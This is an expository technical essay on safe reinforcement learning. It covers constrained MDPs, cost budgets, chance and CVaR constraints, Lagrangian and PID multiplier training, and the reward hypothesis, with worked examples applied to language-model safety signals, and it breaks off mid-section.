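# Constrained Markov decision processes and safety shields as precedents for separate safety signals in language models

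## Markov decision processes, reward models and what counts as a guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result, called the reward, and shifts toward actions that score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, during both training and deployment. Two of its mechanisms keep safety separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the system a second number, a cost that measures harm, and a budget, which is the maximum cost the designer allows. A shield sits outside the learning system and removes or replaces actions that could break a written safety rule.

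Developers of large language models have borrowed from both constrained Markov decision processes and safety shields. Following the first, they train models against a separate cost for harmful text, and following the second, they put filters between a model and its users. Engineers can measure a robot's torque or its distance to a wall, but no instrument measures how harmful a paragraph is. Developers therefore usually train a second network on human or AI judgements to score the text, and that network makes mistakes. Much of the theory assumes that the cost or rule is given and correct. Whether its guarantees still hold when a fallible network supplies the signal depends on exactly what each guarantee covers and on how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models.

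### States, actions, rewards and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step, and moves to a next state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

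*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the parts of a Markov decision process with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the target is 70°F. The two actions are heater on and heater off. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at rates the thermostat can't control. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The thermostat starts by switching more or less at random and, over many episodes (runs from start to finish), settles on something like that rule.

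Suppose one episode takes the room through 65, 67, 69 and 71°F. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The return is their sum, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9² + 0.9³, about 1.54; at γ = 1, which means no discounting, it is 2. Chance makes the return vary from one episode to the next, so the agent maximises its average, the expected return of the policy π:

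J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

An average of this kind gives the same score to a policy that earns 2 every time and one that earns 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The difference between the two policies hardly matters for comfort in a room, but it can matter a great deal for harm.

### Learning a reward from human preferences

The reward for "a helpful answer" can't be written in one line of code, as the thermostat's can, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from comparisons. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores how helpful a response is. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, an OpenAI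 model that preceded ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the annotators' choices reflect those strengths with some noise. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, with r as the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

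Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model.

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted choice the same. This doesn't matter for a reward, since the best response remains the best. It becomes a problem when developers use the same recipe to train a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. The budget is a fixed number, so a score with an arbitrary zero point does not determine whether a response is within the budget.

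The reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want. When training pushes too hard on it, Lambert writes, the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Developers therefore charge the model for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response, and large when the trained model often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. β sets the strength of the penalty.

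This problem has an exact solution, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses as a starting point for its derivations. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. So the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't forbid any response. A harmful response with a high enough score can still become the most likely one, and if the reference policy already writes harmful text, a model that stays close to it will too.

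### Tokens as actions, or whole responses

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning for language models more stable, defines two ways to treat text generation as an MDP. In the token-level view, each token (a word or piece of a word) is one action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the transition appends the new token. In the response-level view, the whole response is a single action, the state is the prompt alone, and the episode ends after one step.

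Common practice mixes the response-level and token-level views. The reward model scores finished responses, so in token-level training every token but the last receives no reward apart from its share of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction, because the reward is defined for the whole response while the optimisation runs token by token. Developers nearly always set the discount factor γ to 1 because the score applies to the response as a whole, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give early tokens less weight than late ones.

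The meaning of a safety limit depends on whether the action is a whole response or a single token. If it is a response, "at every step" and "in every episode" both mean "in every response". If it is a token, applying a limit at every step requires judging unfinished text, which seldom shows whether the full response will be harmful. A list of household chemicals, for example, may open a safety leaflet or a recipe for poison gas. However, the result of appending a token is fully predictable, unlike the result of a robot's movement, so the uncertainty lies almost entirely in scoring harm. This no longer holds once the model can call tools, run code or browse the web, because the next state then depends on a file system or a website. Lambert expects discounting to become relevant again in such settings, since the model makes separate decisions that each have consequences.

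### Why keep safety out of the reward

The room in the thermostat example might also hold medicine that spoils above 80°F. The original reward is 0 at both 60°F and 85°F, so training treats a chilly room and ruined medicine alike. The designer could subtract a penalty for overheating, but any penalty sets how much comfort makes up for spoiled medicine. The best policy will spoil medicine to keep the room comfortable if the penalty is too low, and may hardly heat the room at all if it is too high. For some limits, no such trade-off makes sense. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station.

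*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for language models. Standard RLHF usually trains one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. The resulting models refuse too much or produce unsafe text, depending on which goal they favor. This diagnosis is plausible but probably incomplete. Lambert recalls early chat models that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and he attributes such refusals to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training. A separate safety signal would not fix refusals caused by a badly written guideline.

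There is also a mathematical reason not to overstate the benefit of a separate cost signal. Kushwaha and colleagues show that once someone fixes the weight on the cost, a constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus the weighted cost. Separation still lets the designer state a limit instead of guessing a weight, and it keeps harm as a separate number that people can inspect and test. OpenAI chose constrained reinforcement learning as the formalism for a set of test environments, but acknowledged in its *Safety Gym* announcement that the field had not agreed on the right one.

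A separate safety signal can act in three places:

- **The training objective.** The signal changes what the model learns, and so every response it later gives.
- **A test before release.** The signal leaves the model as it is and decides whether anyone gets to use it. The method of Chittepu and colleagues limits the cost during training and then tests the result on prompts held back for the purpose; if the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" in place of a model.
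- **A veto at run time.** The signal blocks or replaces a single action. Shields do this for robots, and many chat products have filters that intercept prompts and responses.

### Four questions about a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a safety property holds whenever certain assumptions hold. Two guarantees can sound alike and differ enormously in strength, and four questions bring out the difference:

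1. What quantity does it bound?
2. Does the bound hold on average, in every episode or at every step?
3. Does it hold during training, at convergence or in deployment?
4. On what assumptions does it rest?

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The table shows four of them, which are enough to illustrate the range. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, d is a limit on cost and δ is a small probability. The table omits discounting.

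| Form of the limit | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ d | Single episodes far above d |
| Chance of failure | P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ δ | Rare episodes of any severity |
| Total cost in every episode | P(c₀ + c₁ + … ≤ d) = 1 | Most of the budget gone in one step |
| Cost at every step | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | A long run of costs just under d |

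The thermostat example shows how much the first two forms can differ. Suppose each step above 80°F has a cost of 1. One policy overheats the room in 1% of episodes, for 50 steps each time. Another overheats it in half of all episodes, for one step each time. Both have an expected total cost of 0.5, but their chances of failure are 1% and 50%. A limit on expected cost does still limit the chance of failure, because the chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If that expected number is at most 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this type. It cautions that with discounting, the implication holds only up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1, and that the converse does not hold. The first policy, for example, meets a 1% limit on the chance of failure,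 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 50 times the 0.01 limit.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a limit on average damage still allows some episodes to do much more. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode does exactly 5 units of damage. If only the average must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. One episode in six then does no damage, about a third do more than 5, and roughly one in eighteen does more than 15. For a language model, the average is usually taken over prompts as well, so a model can stay well under the limit while failing badly on one small class of requests. When a single breach can ruin something, as with the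 torque limits on a robot arm that Kushwaha and colleagues mention, the limit has to apply at every step.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot working among people should never injure them, even while it is still learning. A method that raises the weight on the cost only after the agent has exceeded its budget may let the agent exceed it many times before training settles, even if the final policy complies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy executed during learning to keep its expected cost within the budget. Its theorem guarantees this for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ, taken over the randomness of the learning process. Because the guarantee limits only the average cost, any single run of a policy may still exceed the budget. When a model only writes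 text in a closed training run, bad samples hurt nobody, so what matters is whether the finished model is safe. An agent with live tools is more like the robot, because it can cause harm while it is still learning.

The guarantees depend on assumptions, some about the environment and others about the data. For example, one control method in the survey by Wachi and colleagues assumes known linear dynamics. The release test of Chittepu and colleagues needs no description of the prompt distribution, but it needs enough independent samples from it for the average cost to approximately follow a bell curve. The test provides no assurance about kinds of prompts that the sample did not contain.

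For language models, the most important assumption is that the measured cost matches the true cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explicit constraints, such as a torque limit, which a computer can check with a formula, from implicit ones, such as avoiding harmful text, which have no accurate formula and so need a learned function to check them. Chittepu and colleagues bound the expected cost of a model's responses as measured by their cost model. This bound applies to actual harm only to the extent that the cost model's scores match that harm on the text the language model writes after training.

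## Constrained Markov decision processes: a separate cost with a budget

Formally, a CMDP is an MDP in which each step yields a cost c as well as a reward r. The expected total cost of a policy π has the same form as its expected return:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The designer sets a budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) takes this framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book and describes the budgets as restrictions on the set of policies the agent may use. A policy that exceeds any budget is excluded, however much reward it earns, and the agent looks for the highest-reward policy among the rest.

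Because the budget applies to the whole policy, the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, illustrates this with two states, left and right, in an example where only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns no reward and uses no budget, or move right, which earns 1 unit of reward and uses 1 unit of budget. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 unit of reward and adds 1 unit to the budget. If half of all episodes start on the left, the best policy always moves right from there. If three quarters start on the left, it moves one time in three, and if all of them do, it never moves.

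In the response-level view of a language model, the state is the prompt. The best way to handle a risky prompt under a budget therefore depends on how many harmless prompts arrive with it. If the mix of prompts changes after release, a model that met its budget may exceed it even if it responds to each prompt as before.

### Solving a small problem exactly

When the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program gives the exact optimum. (A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.) The unknowns here are not the policy's probabilities but the share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

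x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, which gives the following program, where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)
- subject to Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)
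- with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The agent can spend time in a state only if it starts or arrives there. The third line therefore requires the state's share on the left to equal the starts and arrivals on the right. Dividing x(s, a) by the total share of state s gives the probability that the best policy takes action a in that state.

The resulting policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* proves that stationary policies remain optimal with infinitely many states and actions, as long as one can list them in a sequence. But the program needs one unknown for every pair of state and action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody can write this program down for a language model. It is still useful for language models because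 it shows what the right answer looks like, though a training algorithm can only approximate that answer.

### Two actions and the price of the budget

In a simple example with one state and one step, action A has reward 10 and cost 4, action B has reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 1. For a chatbot, A might be a detailed answer to a risky question and B a vague one. A policy that plays A with probability p has expected reward 4 + 6p and expected cost 4p. The budget requires 4p ≤ 1, so the best policy plays A a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5 and an expected cost of 1.

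No policy that always picks the same action does as well. Always choosing A exceeds the budget, and always choosing B earns only 4. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy without any randomness, but a CMDP may not. Randomness can be hard to justify in practice, and the blog post mentions worries about accountability and reproducibility when chance determines what a customer sees. Ruling it out also makes the problem much harder to solve. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Language models already sample their responses at random, so the objection to randomness matters less for them.

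The usual way to handle a budget is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward. With λ as the weight, or multiplier, the objective is:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the problem is again an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, plus a constant λd. The table shows the results for the two-action problem.

| λ | Penalised reward of A | Penalised reward of B | Best policy | Expected cost | Best value of L |
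|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Always A | 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Always B | 0 | 6 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on the reward that a policy within the budget can earn. The lowest bound, 5.5 at λ = 1.5, equals the true optimum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) relies on a theorem that the lowest bound equals the true optimum for constrained reinforcement learning in general.

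At this point λ is the extra reward per unit of extra budget. If the designer raises the budget from 1 to 1.2, the best policy plays A 30% of the time and gets a reward of 5.8. That is 0.3 more reward for 0.2 more budget, or 1.5 per unit. Once the budget reaches 4, the agent can always play A, and raising the budget further adds no reward.

So the right multiplier gives the right value without determining the right policy. With a fixed weight below 1.5, the best policy always plays A, and with a weight above 1.5, it always plays B. At exactly 1.5 every policy ties, including the one that always plays A and has four times the permitted cost. An algorithm that solves the penalised problem is therefore not guaranteed to return the mixture of one quarter A and three quarters B.

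Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such failures also occur outside contrived problems. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the passage between them. If both regions have low weights, the agent spends half its time in the passage and breaks at least one requirement. If one region has a high weight, the agent never leaves it. When all three places are worth the same, every policy is optimal. Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training, covered in the next section, have to deal with this tendency to jump between extremes.

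### Limits on single episodes

Under the best policy in the two-action problem, three episodes in four have a cost of 0 and one in four has a cost of 4. The average is 1, although no episode has a cost of 1. Averaging makes sense for electricity use, which can be added up across episodes and billed together, but three episodes without an injury do not help a person injured in the fourth.

Stricter limits apply to the distribution of C, the total cost of a single episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the two most common. A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed some level ℓ:

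P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

The value at risk at ε is the lowest level that at most a share ε of episodes exceed, so a chance constraint amounts to requiring that the value at risk be no higher than ℓ. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is, roughly, the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. Its formula is:

CVaR_ε = min over η of (η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε)

The strictest limit requires C ≤ ℓ almost surely, meaning P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1. The next table applies each kind of limit to the two-action problem, with ℓ = 1 and ε = 10%.

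| Limit | Largest share of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 5.5 | 1 |
| At most 10% of episodes above 1 | 10% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 1 | 2.5% | 4.15 | 0.1 |
| Every episode at most 1 | 0% | 4 | 0 |

The order of the first two rows depends on the size of A's cost. Suppose it were 400 instead of 4. The chance constraint would still allow A in 10% of episodes, because it ignores the size of a breach, and the average cost would rise to 40. The budget on the average would cut A's share to 0.25%, and the CVaR limit would cut it to 0.025%. Any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint and the limit on the average at the same level, so CVaR is the safer choice when the worst cases differ a lot in severity.

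A chance constraint can also be written as a CMDP constraint. The designer defines a new cost that is 1 if the episode's total cost ends above ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the new cost is the probability of a breach, and ε is its budget. When ε is small, the new cost is nearly always 0, so training gets very little information from it. CVaR estimates have a similar problem because they depend on the few episodes in the tail.

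Tangri and Calliess avoid counting rare episodes by using only the mean and variance of the cost. From these, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a high cost. The bound is very cautious because it must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. In the two-action problem, it would cut A's share from the 10% that the chance constraint permits to about 0.7%. In their experiments, only their method reliably satisfied the chance constraint during training in all three environments.

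Under an almost-sure limit over several steps, the agent needs to track the cost it has already incurred. Suppose it faces the same two actions three times in a row, with a budget of 4 for the whole episode. A policy without memory can't play A under this limit, because any positive probability of A at each step leaves some chance of playing it twice. It therefore always plays B and earns a reward of 12. A policy that depends on the remaining budget can play A once and B twice, earning 18 at a cost of exactly 4 in every episode.

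When the budget of 4 applies only to the average, the best memoryless policy also earns 18. It plays A with probability 1/3 at each step and exceeds the budget in about 26% of episodes. In this problem, the stricter limit doesn't reduce the reward if the agent can track its accumulated cost.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, builds on this idea. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), it adds the accumulated cost to the state and changes the reward. The agent receives the ordinary reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a reward of minus infinity once the budget is exceeded. Any policy with even a small chance of exceeding the budget then has an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy that never exceeds it is always better if one exists.

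A policy that reads its remaining budget needs a cost signal for as long as it is in use, not just during training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses the same need for policies that track accumulated reward, and suggests that a learned model could keep supplying the reward values. For a language-model agent, that would mean running a cost model throughout each task. If the cost model missed a harmful step, the agent would carry on as though it had budget left.

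### Whether one reward is enough

The case against a separate cost starts from the reward hypothesis. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum over time of a single number, the reward. If he is right, concern for safety is part of the reward, and a CMDP adds only notation.

Decision theory gives this position serious support. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. It rests on four axioms:

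- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** Given a best, a middle and a worst gamble, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. A designer who insists on a separate cost must therefore either already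 have some weight in mind or have preferences that break an axiom.

A preference for staying within a budget does violate the independence axiom, as the two-action problem shows. Suppose any gamble within the budget is better than any gamble over it, and more reward is better among those within it. Then B is better than A, because A's cost of 4 is over the budget. But a mixture of one quarter A and three quarters B is within the budget and earns 5.5. Mixing B with itself in the same proportions just gives B, which earns 4. The mixture containing A is now better, and independence does not allow the preference to reverse in this way.

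Continuity also fails. The mixture that earns 5.5 is better than B, and B is better than A, but adding any amount of A to that mixture pushes it over the budget. So no blend of that mixture and A is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their formal notion of a goal.

This could count against the hypothesis or against budgets. It seems odd that harm in one conversation should become acceptable when others go well, so the criticism of budgets has some force. But a developer chooses one policy for millions of conversations, and capping the total harm across them is a coherent aim, like capping a factory's yearly emissions. One utility can represent such a cap if the gamble is over the whole deployment instead of a single episode. The reward would then have to depend on a running total across every conversation, which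 is not much simpler than a budget.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, raise a different objection, which is that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another has two states with the same two actions available, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the policies that repeat an action are also optimal.

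Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

These examples show that rewards without memory are limited, but they provide little evidence about safety specifically. Bowling and colleagues note that later work repaired the two-state example by adding information to the state. This repair also works for some goals that involve risk, where the best action depends on how lucky the agent has been so far, and it explains why Sauté RL can use a single reward for an almost-sure limit. Only the infinite penalty does not fit the axioms. With any finite penalty, a small enough chance of overspending is worth taking for some extra reward, so a finite penalty guarantees compliance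 only if it is large enough for the particular problem.

The budget on the average is harder to absorb into a reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be formulated with a stationary reward, meaning one that stays the same over time. This does not rule out rewards that change, such as r − λc with a changing λ. The claim that one reward suffices is therefore strongest when the designer can add memory to the state or change the reward during training, and weakest when the designer wants to keep one fixed weight.

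### What a budget adds when a weight would do

A fixed weight can work when the penalised problem has only one best policy. The KL penalty in language-model training ensures this by turning the jump from A to B into a gradual shift. Even then, the weight is a poor way to state a limit, because the right value depends on things unrelated to safety.

Suppose the developers in the two-action problem retrain their reward model, and the reward of A rises from 10 to 20. The critical weight then rises from 1.5 to 4. With λ = 2, the policy switches from always playing B, at zero cost, to always playing A, at a cost of 4. With a budget of 1 instead, the policy plays A a quarter of the time both before and after the retraining.

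The right weight also depends on the environment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that it varies with the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers can search for a weight by trial and error, but Tangri and Calliess warn that this may take too many resources, and that a weight chosen in advance may produce an unsafe policy.

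A budget can also show that the task is impossible within the allowed cost. If B had a cost of 2, no policy could keep the average within 1, so the constrained problem would have no solution. The designer would then have to raise the budget or find a safer action. A weighted objective would still produce a policy, without indicating that its average cost was too high.

The designer still has to choose the budget. Engineers, regulators and passengers can all understand a limit of one collision per thousand hours. A learned cost score has no such unit, and its zero point is arbitrary, so before adopting a budget, developers must check which responses would exceed it and how harmful those responses are.

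## Keeping to the budget during training: multipliers and trust regions

The two-action problem can be solved by hand. For a neural network, nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so training has to find it from samples while the policy changes. Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier λ after each round of training. Trust-region methods limit how far the policy can move in one update, so that its cost can't jump far above the budget. Even if the final policy meets the budget, earlier ones may exceed it, and the methods differ mainly in how well they limit that excess.

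### The Lagrangian training loop

An experiment by Achiam and colleagues shows why the weight on the cost has to adapt. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed weight of 1 on the cost, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

The Lagrangian method starts from some weight, often zero, and corrects it as training goes on. Each round has four steps:

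1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode, which gives an estimate of J_c(π).
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases J(π) − λJ_c(π).
4. Raise λ if the estimated cost is over the budget d, and lower it if the cost is under:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c(π) − d))

The constant K sets how fast the multiplier moves. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause a very large change to the policy. They also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, since a single network that predicted the penalised reward would be out of date whenever λ changed. Safe RLHF, a method for language models covered in a later section, uses the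 same kind of multiplier.

In the two-action problem, action A has reward 10 and cost 4, action B has reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 1. Suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0, K = 0.2, and each round finds the exact best policy for the current λ. Each round that chooses A raises λ by 0.6, and each round that chooses B lowers it by 0.2.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always A | 4 |
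| 2 | 0.6 | Always A | 4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Always A | 4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Always B | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | Always B | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Always A | 4 |
| 7 | 2.0 | Always B | 0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | Always B | 0 |
| 9 | 1.6 | Always B | 0 |

Round 10 is the same as round 6, so the pattern of one A and three Bs repeats forever. Over each cycle the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 5.5, which is the optimum, but no single round produces the optimal policy. Stopping training after round 6 gives a policy with four times the permitted cost, and stopping after round 7 gives one that uses none of the budget.

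Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if λ keeps updating, the long-run average cost stays within budget with probability one, and the long-run average reward comes within a small distance of the optimum that shrinks with K. The proof requires a policy that is strictly within the budget, bounded costs, and unbiased estimates of the average cost. It gives no guarantee about the policy from any particular round, so they suggest making λ an input to the policy, training the policy on many values of λ, and continuing to update λ after deployment. Like Sauté RL, this approach needs a working cost signal for as long as the policy is in use. A developer could also save the policies from rounds 6 to 9 and pick one at random for each episode, but serving several copies of a large language model would be expensive.

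### Why the cost overshoots, and how PID control damps it

Real training changes the policy gradually, so the cost oscillates smoothly instead of switching abruptly as in the table. It oscillates because the multiplier λ depends on the sum of all past excesses. λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling, and peaks when the cost gets back to the budget. The pressure to reduce cost is then strongest, so the cost drops well below the budget. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the budget. By then λ is at its lowest, so the cost overshoots again.

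Control engineers call a rule that responds to accumulated error integral control. The multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which Stooke and colleagues describe as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. They draw on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr of the simpler case in which the cost must equal the limit. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g(x) for the excess cost, then in continuous time:

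x″ + A·x′ + K·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the parameters back toward the limit. The friction is A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. With too little friction, the parameters swing back and forth across the limit.

An agent can also improve faster than the multiplier adjusts. In the circle experiment, a robot trained with an adaptive multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350. It then learned to run, and its cost spiked before the multiplier had adjusted. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler agents within their limits but greatly reduced their reward.

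Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, which gives PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, one of the most widely used methods in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_c(π) − d. I is the running sum of excesses, which can't go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

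Suppose the budget is 25, all three constants are 0.1, and the cost goes from 30 to 40 and then down to 28. Suppose also that the running sum is 20 after the round at 40. In the next round, the integral term rises from 2.0 to 2.3, although the cost is nearly back within budget. The proportional term falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and the derivative term from 1.0 to 0. With all three terms, λ drops from 4.5 to 2.6, so the pressure to reduce the cost eases before the cost undershoots the budget. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction.

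With the ordinary method, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks. A large K_I removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term kept the reward high and reduced the total excess cost during training across a wide range of K_I, in all four environments where they measured it. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

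Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times as large, so a controller tuned for the original rewards reacts too slowly with the larger ones. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. Training then went almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Retraining a reward model can change the scale of its scores, so a similar correction would probably help with learned rewards too.

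The benefit of PID control is less certain outside these experiments. *Saute RL* (2022) compares a PID multiplier with an ordinary one on its own tasks and finds no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. One possible reason is that a well-chosen K_I already removes much of the oscillation, as it did in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. PID control makes the choice of K_I matter less, but it still requires running a policy to estimate its cost, and it can't account for a new kind of harm before it happens.

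### What a zero duality gap guarantees

The duality gap is the difference between the true optimum and the lowest of the upper bounds that the penalised problem gives for different values of λ. In the two-action problem it is zero. Many optimisation problems have a gap, and reinforcement learning lacks the convex structure that usually rules one out. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is still zero if the reward and cost of each step stay within fixed limits and some policy is strictly within every budget.

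The proof uses P(d), the best reward available at budget d. In the two-action problem, P(d) is 4 + 1.5d up to d = 4 and stays at 10 after that. The gap is zero if this curve never bends upward. The linear program in the previous section described a policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Averaging the shares of the best policies for two budgets gives the shares of a third policy, whose reward and cost are halfway between theirs. The best reward at the halfway budget is therefore at least the average of the two rewards. The same argument works for any other mixture, so the curve never bends upward.

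This justifies searching for a multiplier, because the search doesn't inherently sacrifice reward. We can conclude much less from it about the policy that training produces, for several reasons.

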